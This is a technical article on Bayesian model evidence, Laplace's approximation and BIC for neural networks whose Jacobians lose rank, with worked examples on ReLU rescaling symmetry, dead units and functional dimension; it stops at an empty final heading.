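# Bayesian model evidence, Laplace approximations and normalised maximum likelihood in neural networks with rank-deficient Jacobians

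## Evidence, Laplace's approximation and the rank of the Jacobian

Bayesian model evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the probability a statistical model assigns to a set of data, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. Statisticians use it to choose between models of the same data. Fit alone is a poor guide because a model with more parameters can nearly always fit the data more closely, including the noise. Schwarz (1978) noted in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* that choosing the model with the highest likelihood invariably means choosing the largest one. The evidence penalises flexibility, as do methods based on description length, which rank models by how briefly they can encode the data.

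Researchers can't compute the evidence exactly for most models, so they usually use Laplace's approximation, whose formula contains the determinant of a matrix of second derivatives. In a neural network, that matrix depends on the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The Jacobian often has a lower rank than the formula assumes. The determinant can then be zero, and the formula gives infinity or a penalty of the wrong size. Researchers have proposed several measures of a network's complexity that still work when the rank is too low, but they disagree about which to use.

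### Likelihood, prior, posterior and evidence

Take a regression problem with n data points. A network with d adjustable parameters, collected in a vector θ, turns each input into one or more real numbers. Stack all its outputs on the data into one list f(θ) with N entries, so that N equals n when there is one output per data point, and call the matching list of measurements y. Suppose that each measurement equals the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The *likelihood*, the probability density of the data at given parameters, is then

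p(y | θ) = (2πσ²)^(−N/2) · exp( −‖y − f(θ)‖² / 2σ² ).

It is high where the squared error is small. The *prior* p(θ) is a distribution that states which parameter values are plausible before the data arrive. A common choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² for each parameter, which has the same effect on training as weight decay. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

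p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The denominator is the *evidence*:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, describe the evidence as the probability of generating the dataset by drawing parameters at random from the prior. When we fit a single model, it is only a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. It matters when we compare models, which MacKay (2003) calls the second level of inference in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*. If two models were equally plausible before we saw the data, the ratio of their evidences is their posterior odds.

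### Why the evidence penalises needless complexity

The evidence, as a function of the data y, is a probability distribution over possible datasets, so its total is one. A flexible model can produce many different datasets and has to spread this probability thinly across them, so a rigid model that can produce only a few datasets has higher evidence when one of those few is observed.

MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the last plus a fixed integer, where the integer and the starting number can each be anything from −50 to 50. Exactly one of the 101 × 101 combinations fits, so the evidence is about 0.0001. Another theory generates each number from the previous one by a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. It can also fit all four numbers exactly, but only with a tiny share of the coefficients it allows, so its evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹².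 The evidence favours the simpler theory by about forty million to one, even though the calculation includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

With continuous parameters the same effect takes the form of the *Occam factor*. Consider a model with one parameter w, a uniform prior of width W and a posterior with a single narrow peak of width w₀. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, so

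evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (w₀ / W).

The ratio w₀/W is the Occam factor, the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. If the prior allows a range of 10 and the data narrow the parameter to a range of 0.1, the factor is 0.01, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6 (logarithms here are natural). If the data do not constrain the parameter, the posterior is as wide as the prior, the factor is 1 and there is no penalty. The penalty therefore depends on how far the data narrow the parameters down, and the number of parameters is at best a proxy for it. Much of the trouble with rank-deficient networks comes from formulas that penalise parameters the data do not constrain.

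The prior must be proper, meaning that it has a finite total, and its width affects the evidence. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) gives the example of a single observation x with noise of variance 1. One model fixes the mean at zero, and the other gives the mean a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s. At x = 3, the second model's evidence is 8.6 times higher than the first's if s is 10, but 11 times lower if s is 1000, even though x is still three noise standard deviations from zero. As s grows without limit, the evidence favours the first model whatever the data, an effect called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For this reason, MacKay calls evidences computed with improper priors meaningless.

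An ideal code built on a model encodes the data in −log₂ p(y) bits, where p(y) is the evidence, plus a constant that depends on the precision of the measurements. Ranking models by evidence, highest first, is therefore the same as ranking them by code length, shortest first. Other codes, such as normalised maximum likelihood, use the best fit to each possible dataset instead of an average over a prior.

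### Laplace's approximation

The integral over θ has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Laplace's method replaces the integrand with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature at that peak, because a Gaussian integral has a closed form. Immer (2020) sets out the derivation for networks in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*.

Write h(θ) = −log [ p(y | θ) p(θ) ], so that the evidence is the integral of exp(−h(θ)). Let θ̂ be the parameter vector at which h is smallest, which is the peak of the posterior. Expand h around θ̂ to second order. The first-order term vanishes because the gradient is zero at the minimum, which leaves

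h(θ) ≈ h(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂),

where A, the Hessian, is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of h at θ̂. Substituting this into the integral gives

p(y) ≈ p(y | θ̂) p(θ̂) · ∫ exp( −½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ) dθ.

Now turn the coordinate axes to point along the eigenvectors of A, whose eigenvalues are a₁ to a_d. The integral falls apart into d separate one-dimensional integrals, and the one along direction i equals √(2π/aᵢ). Their product is (2π)^(d/2) times (det A)^(−½), because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Taking logarithms gives Laplace's approximation to the evidence:

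log p(y) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) + log p(θ̂) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det A.

The first term measures the fit to the data. The other three sum to the logarithm of the Occam factor for d parameters, where √(2π/aᵢ) serves as the posterior's width along direction i. High curvature means a narrow posterior and a heavy penalty. As an eigenvalue aᵢ shrinks towards zero, this nominal width grows without limit and −½ log det A goes to plus infinity.

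Laplace's approximation relies on three conditions. First, the posterior must have one isolated peak, which Mattei adds must lie in the interior of the parameter space. Several equivalent peaks created by relabelling the parameters cause little trouble, and MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, simply multiplies the result by their number. This doesn't work for a continuous ridge of equally good parameters, since no finite number of Gaussians covers it. Second, A must have an inverse, which at the peak means that all its eigenvalues are positive. Third, there must be many data points. The log-likelihood is a sum over data points, so its curvature grows in proportion to n and the posterior's width shrinks like 1/√n. With enough data, a quadratic describes h well throughout the region the posterior occupies. When h is exactly quadratic, as in a model linear in its parameters with Gaussian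 noise and a Gaussian prior, Laplace's formula is exact for any amount of data.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The same growth with n leads to a cruder formula that needs no Hessian. For large n, A is close to nF, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood for one data point. The determinant of a d-by-d matrix multiplied by n grows by a factor nᵈ, so

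½ log det A ≈ (d/2) log n + ½ log det F.

Of the terms in Laplace's formula, only the fit and (d/2) log n grow with n. Dropping the rest gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), here in the scale of the log evidence:

log p(y) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) − (d/2) log n.

Many texts multiply this score by −2. Each parameter lowers the score by ½ log n, about 3.5 at a thousand data points and 6.9 at a million. Dropping the prior leaves an error that stays bounded as n grows but does not shrink to zero.

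Schwarz introduced the criterion and contrasted it with Akaike's earlier proposal to subtract 1 for each parameter. Schwarz's penalty is larger when there are at least eight data points. The 1978 proof covers only exponential-family distributions in which the competing models are flat subspaces of the parameter space. In that class the matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix, which Schwarz takes to be positive definite and therefore invertible, as BIC requires. If det F is zero, the term ½ log det F, which the derivation drops as a constant, is minus infinity, and counting all d parameters in the coefficient of log n is no longer justified.

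### The Jacobian and the Gauss–Newton matrix

For a network, the curvature comes largely from the Jacobian J, the N × d matrix with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂θⱼ, where N is the number of outputs on the data and d is the number of parameters. A small parameter change δ changes the outputs by Jδ, to first order.

The negative log-likelihood is ‖y − f(θ)‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient is −Jᵀ(y − f)/σ², and differentiating once more gives its Hessian:

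[ JᵀJ − Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ ] / σ².

The first part needs only first derivatives of the network. The second multiplies each remaining error by the network's own second derivatives, and Immer notes that it vanishes in two cases: when every error is zero, and when the network is linear in its parameters. The *Gauss–Newton matrix* keeps the first part alone, JᵀJ/σ². With the Gaussian prior added, the curvature in Laplace's formula becomes

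A ≈ JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ²,

where I is the identity matrix.

Practitioners have several reasons to prefer this version. Second derivatives of a large network take a lot of computation, and they do not exist everywhere for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The full Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues at the point where training stops, which *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) cites as a reason for the substitution. JᵀJ never has negative eigenvalues. Using it is equivalent to replacing the network with its linear approximation at θ̂, f(θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂), and for Gaussian noise Laplace's method then gives the exact evidence of that linear model. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses this curvature to choose network architectures and hyperparameters.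 *laplax* (2025), which describes a software package for Laplace approximations, lists the log marginal likelihood among its tools for model selection.

The Gauss–Newton matrix JᵀJ has the same rank r as J. If JᵀJv = 0, then ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv = 0, so Jv = 0. The two matrices therefore have the same null space. A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows or columns, so r ≤ min(N, d).

### Column rank and row rank

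J can lack full column rank or full row rank. *Column-rank deficiency* means that r is less than d. Some nonzero parameter change v then satisfies Jv = 0, so it leaves every output on the data unchanged to first order, and the d-by-d matrix JᵀJ is singular. This always happens when a network has more parameters than outputs on the data, because r ≤ N < d.

*Row-rank deficiency* means that r is less than N. Some linear combination of the outputs then stays fixed, to first order, however the parameters move, and the N-by-N matrix JJᵀ is singular. A model with fewer parameters than outputs always has this property. This is the ordinary situation in statistics, as when a straight line cannot pass through every point of a scatter plot. When d is at least N, the number of parameters does not cause row-rank deficiency, which occurs only if the rows of J are linearly dependent.

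| Rows of J | N, d, r | det JᵀJ | det JJᵀ | Deficient in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | 2, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | columns |
| (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | columns and rows |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 | rows |

In the top row of the table, the parameter change (1, 1, −1) has no effect on either output, but other parameter changes can move the two outputs independently. The matrix below it has the same shape, but the second output always changes by exactly twice as much as the first. The last matrix comes from a regression with more data than parameters. Every parameter change affects the outputs, and the change in the third output is always the sum of the changes in the other two.

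The distinction matters because Laplace's formula uses JᵀJ, the curvature in parameter space, while JJᵀ describes the outputs. Under a Gaussian prior of variance τ², the outputs of the linearised network have covariance τ²JJᵀ. If JJᵀ is singular, the prior confines the outputs to a lower-dimensional set, so they have no probability density on the full N-dimensional space. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but JᵀJ has d − r zero eigenvalues and JJᵀ has N − r.

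Because of this, either matrix can serve to compute the determinant in Laplace's formula once a prior is present. Immer and colleagues use an identity which, for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, reads

det( JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ² ) = det( τ²JJᵀ + σ²I ) / ( σ^(2N) τ^(2d) ).

With σ = τ = 1, the first matrix in the table gives 8 on each side, and the second gives 11. Both values are finite even though JᵀJ is singular, because the prior adds a positive amount to each of its eigenvalues.

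### Regular and singular models

Rank deficiency on a particular dataset may disappear with more data. A straight line θ₁ + θ₂x fitted to a single data point has the Jacobian (1, x), which is column-rank deficient, but adding a second point at a different x gives it full column rank. For other models no amount of data helps, and statisticians distinguish the two kinds. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) calls a model *regular* if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter, and *singular* otherwise.

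The straight-line model is regular. Each pair (θ₁, θ₂) gives a different line, and the determinant of the model's Fisher matrix is the variance of the inputs divided by σ⁴, which is positive as long as the inputs vary.

The model f(x) = (θ₁ + θ₂)x, a line through the origin whose slope is the sum of two parameters, is singular. Its output depends only on the sum, so the two columns of J are identical and r is 1 on any dataset with a nonzero input. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) studies linear regressions of this type, for which the exact evidence has a closed form. With σ = τ = 1 and a thousand data points whose squared inputs add up to 1000, the determinant term in the exact log evidence is −3.80, compared with −3.45 for the same line with a single slope parameter. The BIC penalty is 3.45 for the single-parameter version and 6.91 for the redundant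 one, though both describe the same set of lines.

In general, the exact penalty in Rao's models grows like (r/2) log n, so BIC underestimates the log evidence by ((d − r)/2) log n. With six parameters and data that constrain only one direction, the gap at n = 1000 is 17.3, a factor of about thirty million in the evidence. (Rao's formal statement of the error has the opposite sign, but the experiments show BIC falling below the exact value.) Laplace's formula, with the prior kept in A, is exact because these models are linear. BIC's error comes from replacing A with nF, where F has no inverse.

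In nonlinear models, the Gaussian approximation itself can fail. Bhattacharya and colleagues take an example from Sumio Watanabe, a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x). The function is zero if either parameter is zero, so when the true function is zero, the best parameters form a cross along the two axes. For inputs 1 and 2, the Jacobian at θ = (1, 1) has rows (0.76, 0.42) and (0.96, 0.14) and rank 2. At (0, 1) its second column is zero and its rank is 1, and at the centre of the cross every entry is zero. The likelihood has no single peak, and its curvature at the centre does not describe it anywhere else on the cross. Averaging over the prior then lowers the evidence by a factor that shrinks like (log n)/√n, whereas BIC, which counts two parameters, implies 1/n. Watanabe's theory covers such cases by replacing d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient.

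Mattei's list of singular models includes mixture models, factor analysis, hidden Markov models and deep neural networks. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is singular at every nontrivial setting of the weights. They also argue that, because the derivation of BIC applies only to regular models, there is "a serious mathematical error" in the familiar argument that BIC rules out deep networks. That argument holds that, with millions of parameters, the penalty of (d/2) log n would outweigh any improvement in fit.

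## Where a ReLU network's Jacobian loses rank

A ReLU (rectified linear) unit with inputs x, weights w and bias b outputs max(0, w·x + b). The unit is on for a given input if w·x + b is positive and off otherwise, and the network's *activation pattern* records which units are on for which data points. While the pattern stays the same, the network's outputs on the data are polynomials in the weights and biases, because each unit that is on outputs w·x + b and each unit that is off outputs zero. When a parameter change switches a unit on or off for some data point, the outputs are given by a different set of polynomials.

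A ReLU network's Jacobian loses some rank at every setting of the parameters because of a symmetry that all ReLU units share. It can lose more rank depending on the activation pattern, and this further loss can extend over whole regions of parameter space.

### The rescaling symmetry

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's function unchanged. Since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), the unit's output is multiplied by c, and the division cancels that factor.

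Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights w and bias b by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights u by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Increasing c slightly from 1 moves the parameters in the direction v = (w, b, −u), with zeros for all other parameters, so Jv = 0. This holds on any dataset, so collecting more data does not restore full rank, and the symmetry alone makes the network's Fisher matrix singular.

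Each hidden unit supplies one such direction, and at almost all parameter settings these directions are linearly independent. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, concluded that the rank of J, for any set of inputs at which the derivatives exist, is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The bound also holds at the exceptional settings where the directions are dependent, for example when all of a unit's weights are zero and v vanishes, because the rank of a continuously varying matrix can drop at an isolated point but cannot rise there.

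A ReLU network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units, one output and no biases has 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 parameters, but its Jacobian has rank at most 200. This is because each hidden unit can be rescaled, without changing the network's function, until its outgoing weight is 1 or −1, which leaves ten adjustable weights per unit.

The symmetry rules out only full column rank. With 50 data points, this network's Jacobian has 50 rows, and nothing in the argument prevents it from having rank 50, which is full row rank.

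### Dead units and dead layers

A dead unit outputs zero on every data point. Unless its sum is exactly zero for some data point, it stays off when the parameters change slightly, so the columns of J for its incoming weights and bias are zero. The columns for its outgoing weights are also zero, because those weights multiply its output. If 5 of the 20 hidden units in the example are dead, 55 columns of J are zero. Each of the 15 live units adds at most 10 to the rank, so the bound on the rank falls from 200 to 150.

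A first-layer unit with nonzero weights is active for some inputs, so new data can activate it even if it is dead on the current data. A deeper unit can be dead for every possible input, because its inputs are outputs of other ReLU units and therefore never negative. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) uses this example to show that the rank can be deficient throughout an open set of parameters. Grigsby and colleagues proved in 2022 that the rank is always below the rescaling bound when a unit is dead for all inputs and stays dead under small parameter changes.

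Suppose the prior draws each parameter independently from a distribution symmetric about zero. A unit beyond the first hidden layer with k inputs then has all its weights and its bias negative with probability 1/2^(k+1), which is a lower bound on the probability that it is dead. The resulting lower bound on the chance of at least one dead unit is under 0.05 for ten layers of ten units and under 0.0002 for twenty layers of twenty units. The bound is always positive, but Grigsby and colleagues call it extremely weak for wide networks.

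Whole layers can also die. Suppose a layer of three ReLU units feeds another layer of three in a network without biases. If all nine weights between them are negative, every unit in the second layer outputs zero for every input, so the network's output and every entry of J are zero. Under a symmetric independent prior, all nine weights are negative with probability 1/2⁹ = 1/512. Adding biases to the second layer lowers the probability to 1/4096, since the three biases must be negative too. If the later layers have biases, the output is a constant that need not be zero, and a network with one output has a Jacobian of rank at most 1.

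When a layer is dead, the Jacobian loses row rank as well as column rank. Without biases, a dead layer also gives a single set of outputs positive prior probability, which affects the evidence. This probability shrinks very quickly with width. For two layers of ten units without biases, the chance that all hundred weights between them are negative is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

### Why the loss can fill a region

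Networks with smooth activations also lose rank, but if the activation is analytic, the rank is the same at almost all parameter settings. An analytic function, such as tanh, equals its Taylor series near every point. With such an activation, every entry of J is an analytic function of the parameters, and so is every *minor* of J, the determinant of a square block made from some of its rows and columns. The rank of J is the size of its largest nonzero minor. An analytic function on the whole parameter space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so J has its highest rank except on a set of measure zero. A prior with a density gives that set probability zero.

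The network f(x) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x) from the previous section shows this directly. On the inputs 1 and 2, J is a 2-by-2 matrix, and its determinant works out as

2θ₁ · tanh θ₂ · (1 − cosh 2θ₂) / cosh² 2θ₂.

This is zero only on the cross where θ₁ or θ₂ is zero. The cross has no area, but it still affects the evidence when the true function is zero.

The argument fails for ReLU because max(0, z) is not analytic at zero. Each minor of J is a polynomial within an activation region, the set of parameters that share an activation pattern, but the polynomial can change from one region to the next. A minor can therefore be zero throughout one region and nonzero almost everywhere in a neighbouring one.

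Bona-Pellissier and colleagues work through a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = b·max(0, ax + c) + e, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. At these inputs, ax + c equals c, a + c and 2a + c. The three lines where one of these values is zero divide the (a, c) plane into six wedges, one for each activation pattern. If a and c have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance, each wedge's prior probability is proportional to its angle.

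| Inputs for which the unit is on | Rank of J | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 32.4% |
| 0 only | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2 only | 2 | 5.1% |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 5.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 32.4% |

When the unit is off for all three inputs, only the constant e affects the outputs. When it is on for all three, the outputs lie on a straight line, which is determined by its slope and intercept. J reaches rank 3 only if the unit is on for exactly two of the inputs. The prior probability of full row rank is therefore 17.6%, even though the network has four parameters for three outputs.

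Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with an analytic output function. For any finite set of inputs, the parameter space consists of finitely many disjoint open sets, apart from a closed set of measure zero, and both the activation pattern and the rank of J are constant on each open set. The activation pattern therefore determines the rank almost everywhere. The exceptions include b = 0 in the example, where the outputs no longer depend on a or c.

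Near any parameter in these open sets, the outputs that small parameter changes can produce form a smooth surface of dimension r. The nearby parameters that give the same outputs, exactly and not only to first order, form a smooth surface of dimension d − r. The likelihood is constant on this second surface, so when r is less than d, any likelihood maximum in these sets lies on a ridge.

### The highest rank an architecture can reach

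The rank of J depends on both the data and the parameters. To isolate the dependence on the parameters, Grigsby and colleagues (2022) define the *functional dimension* at a given parameter as the largest rank that J reaches there over all finite sets of inputs. This is the number of independent ways a small parameter change can alter the function.

Their main finding is that functional dimension varies across the parameter space of a single architecture. One of their examples has one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on the output, so it has seven parameters and a rescaling bound of five. In one open region of parameter space the functional dimension is five, because the network's graph has two adjustable bends, two adjustable slopes and an adjustable height. In another open region, the first hidden unit never affects the output. The function is zero up to a bend and then rises in a straight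 line, so the functional dimension is two.

Even two parameter settings that compute the same function can differ. The same architecture can produce max(0, x + 1) as

max(0, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) + 1)

or as

max(0, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 2)).

Grigsby and colleagues show that the functional dimension is at least four at the first setting and two at the second. A complexity measure based on the rank of J can therefore differ between two networks that make identical predictions.

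Grigsby and colleagues proved in 2022 that an architecture reaches the rescaling bound at some setting of its parameters if each layer is narrower than the one before. The one exception is a chain of four or more layers with a single unit each. Every function such a chain can compute has at most three straight pieces and can be described by four numbers, so the chain's functional dimension is four however long it is.

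*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that, for architectures with no hidden layer narrower than the input, a set of parameters of positive measure has no *hidden symmetries*. At these parameters, rescaling and reordering the hidden units are the only ways to change them without changing the function.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the most general answer. If the input layer and all hidden layers have width at least two, there is a nonempty open set of parameters that the function determines uniquely, up to rescaling and reordering. The largest functional dimension of any such architecture, over all parameters and inputs, is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The result does not establish how much of the parameter space attains this maximum. Grillo and Montúfar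 also construct open sets of parameters that have further redundancy even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function, so removing dead or duplicate units does not always restore the missing rank.

### How often networks fall short of that rank

The 2023 paper by Grigsby and colleagues describes ways the Jacobian can lose rank besides dead units. If two units in consecutive layers are never on for the same input, the weight between them has no effect and the rank falls by one. A unit in a later layer can also cancel the influence of certain earlier parameters by being off wherever they would make a difference. If the outputs of one layer all lie in a flat set of lower dimension than the layer's width, a unit in the next layer can tilt its boundary around that set without changing its output.

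To estimate how common these losses are, they drew 5000 random initialisations for each of several architectures, with standard weight scaling. The networks had one output, and the input dimension equalled the hidden-layer width. They computed the rank of J on random Gaussian inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible rank so that the number of rows did not limit the result. With four layers of weights, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached the maximum functional dimension at widths 5, 10 and 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. A finite sample of inputs can only underestimate functional dimension, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

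Depth thus makes the additional rank loss more common. The effect of width is less clear. When Grigsby and colleagues held the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly. All these networks are tiny by current standards and have random weights.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues tracked the rank of J while training networks on 6000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed it on the training images, 20,000 test images, and random Gaussian inputs. Their main example had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 10 outputs. It has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so the rank cannot exceed 25,630. On the training images, J has 60,000 rows, more than its number of columns, so its rank there is a measure of column rank.

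On random inputs, the rank fell from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769 over 3000 passes through the training data. On the training images it fell steadily throughout training, and on the test images it fell more slowly. In most of the other runs, the rank on random inputs stayed at or near the maximum to the end. So across all possible inputs, nearly as many independent parameter directions affected the output, to first order, as the architecture permits, but far fewer did on images of digits. Part of this gap arises because a pixel that is black in every image gives a zero column for each weight attached to it, whatever the activation function. That cannot explain the fall during training, since the images did not change.

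Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also varied the width of the hidden layers from 1 to 85. The maximum rank grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, while the rank on the training and test images grew more and more slowly. From width 65 upwards, the maximum exceeds the 60,000 rows that the training images supply, so the number of rows limits the rank on those images. But the rank on the test images also levelled off, even though they supply 200,000 rows. Adding noise to the images pushed the rank back towards the maximum. Replacing some of the training labels with random ones also raised the rank, most clearly in the wider networks. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues interpret these results as a form of implicit regularisation, in which training favours regions where the rank is low. They acknowledge that they have no formal link between the rank and how well a network predicts new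 data.

### Full row rank in wide networks

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, found that the Jacobian J has full row rank in most activation regions. Their networks have one output, so full row rank means that the rank r equals n, the number of data points. If the network has d > n parameters, J still has at least d − n null directions.

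A Jacobian can easily have full row rank without full column rank. With 50 data points, the earlier network with 220 parameters and 5 dead units can have full row rank (r = 50) and still be 170 short of full column rank. More data could raise the rank to at most 150 as long as those 5 units stayed dead.

Karhadkar and colleagues care about row rank because full row rank rules out bad local minima. If training has stopped at a point where the gradient is well defined, Jᵀ(f − y) = 0. If J has rank n, the only solution is f = y, so the network fits the data perfectly.

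Karhadkar and colleagues begin with networks that have q inputs, one layer of k hidden units and no biases. For a given data point, the entry of J for the weight from input s to unit i is the product of the unit's outgoing weight, the value of input s, and 1 if the unit is on or 0 if it is off. The outgoing weights only rescale columns, so they do not affect the rank of this part of J as long as none of them is zero. For generic data, the rank then depends only on the activation pattern. They show that all but a fraction ε of patterns give rank n, where n is the number of data points, if k is at least n/q and also at least a constant times log(n/(εq)). They call the overparameterisation mild because the first condition requires only as many hidden-layer weights as data points.

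That fraction is a share of all conceivable patterns, including those that no choice of weights can produce. If q is at least n and the data are in general position, every pattern can be produced. With 10 inputs and 1000 data points, however, a single unit can produce only about 5 × 10²¹ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns, so what is true of most conceivable patterns may not be true of the ones the unit can produce.

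For a network with one-dimensional input and biases, the count includes only activation patterns that occur. Each unit switches at one point on the line, so it has only 2n possible patterns on n data points, and J has full rank once the units have enough different patterns. A width of 2n log(n/ε) is enough for full rank in all but a fraction ε of the regions, which comes to 1521 hidden units for 100 data points and ε = 0.05.

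Regions also differ in size, and a prior weighs them by volume. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. It requires generic data that are sufficiently spread out, which they measure by a number γ between 0 and 1. For every nonzero vector u, a random unit's activation pattern a over the data must satisfy uᵀa = 0 with probability at most 1 − γ. J then has rank n with probability at least 1 − ε if

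k ≥ (8/γ²) log(q/ε) + (2/γ)(n/q + 1).

Data points at right angles to each other have γ = ½. With 100 of them in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a width of 252 hidden units. If two of the points have a correlation of 0.99, γ is at most 0.045 and the width rises to about 30,000. Nearly identical inputs almost always switch on the same units, which makes their rows of J nearly identical. The theorem gives a sufficient width, so narrower networks may well be enough.

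Their experiments support this. They drew random Gaussian data and random weights and biases for networks with one hidden layer, and recorded how often J had full row rank in 100 trials for each combination of input dimension q, width k and number of data points n. As the width increased, J went from often being rank-deficient to having full rank in nearly every trial. With a fixed input dimension, the width at which this happened grew in proportion to n, and more slowly when the inputs had more dimensions. When the input dimension grew in proportion to n, the required width stayed constant. Both patterns match the condition that k be at least of the order of n/q.

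For deep networks, their guarantee has stricter conditions. It again counts conceivable patterns, and it requires the last hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the number of data points. The MNIST networks above are far too narrow, with at most 85 units per layer for 6000 training images.

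## Which quantities diverge and which stay finite

The exact evidence of a ReLU network is finite even if its Jacobian J is rank-deficient over whole regions of parameter space. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², the likelihood of N outputs is at most (2πσ²)^(−N/2), the value it takes when the network fits the data perfectly. The evidence is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so it has the same upper bound. It is also positive, because the likelihood is positive at every parameter setting. For 100 outputs and σ = 0.1, the log evidence is at most 138.4, regardless of the number of parameters or the rank of J.

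This argument needs a proper prior and a noise level fixed above zero. Infinities appear when a formula leaves out the prior, when the noise shrinks to zero, or when the noise level has its own prior that allows values near zero.

### Laplace's formula with and without the prior

If J lacks full column rank and the curvature A in Laplace's formula leaves out the prior, the formula gives a log evidence of plus infinity. For a linear model this is correct under a flat prior, one with the same density everywhere, because the likelihood is constant along any null direction of J and its integral along that direction is infinite.

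Write δ = 1/τ² for the precision of a Gaussian prior of variance τ², and hᵢ for the eigenvalues of JᵀJ/σ². With the prior included, the eigenvalues of A are hᵢ + δ, and the prior's normalising constant supplies a factor √δ for each parameter. Putting these into Laplace's formula gives

log p(y) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) − δ‖θ̂‖²/2 − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/δ).

A null direction has hᵢ = 0 and adds log 1 = 0 to the penalty. A direction with hᵢ = 100 and δ = 1 adds 2.31. If J has rank r, only r directions add to the penalty.

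Widening the prior raises each of these r penalties. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the penalty for the direction with hᵢ = 100 is 9.21, and as δ goes to zero the log evidence goes to minus infinity, which is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. The log evidence for the same rank-deficient network can therefore be plus infinity if the formula omits the prior's curvature, or minus infinity if the prior becomes infinitely wide.

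This formula is exact at any rank for the linear models Rao studied. Rao's experiments measured BIC's excess penalty of ((d − r)/2) log n.

The main experiment used d = 6 parameters and ranks r from 1 to 6. Rao generated data from each model at sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 400 and upwards, subtracted the exact log evidence from the BIC score, and fitted a straight line to the difference against log n. The last column shows the results of the same procedure with the penalty (r/2) log n in place of (d/2) log n.

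| Rank r | Predicted slope, −(d − r)/2 | BIC's slope | Slope with penalty (r/2) log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures come from one representative run. In another comparison, a full-rank model gave a slope of 0.20 where the predicted slope is zero, so the fitted slopes can be off by about 0.2.

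Rao also wrote the same three-dimensional subspace with three columns and with six. The exact log evidences were nearly equal, at −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 with three columns and −301.75 with six, a difference of almost 8. With a penalty based on the rank, both versions scored −293.80. That score is still at least 3.7 above the exact values, because it omits every term that does not grow with n.

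### When the flat set is curved

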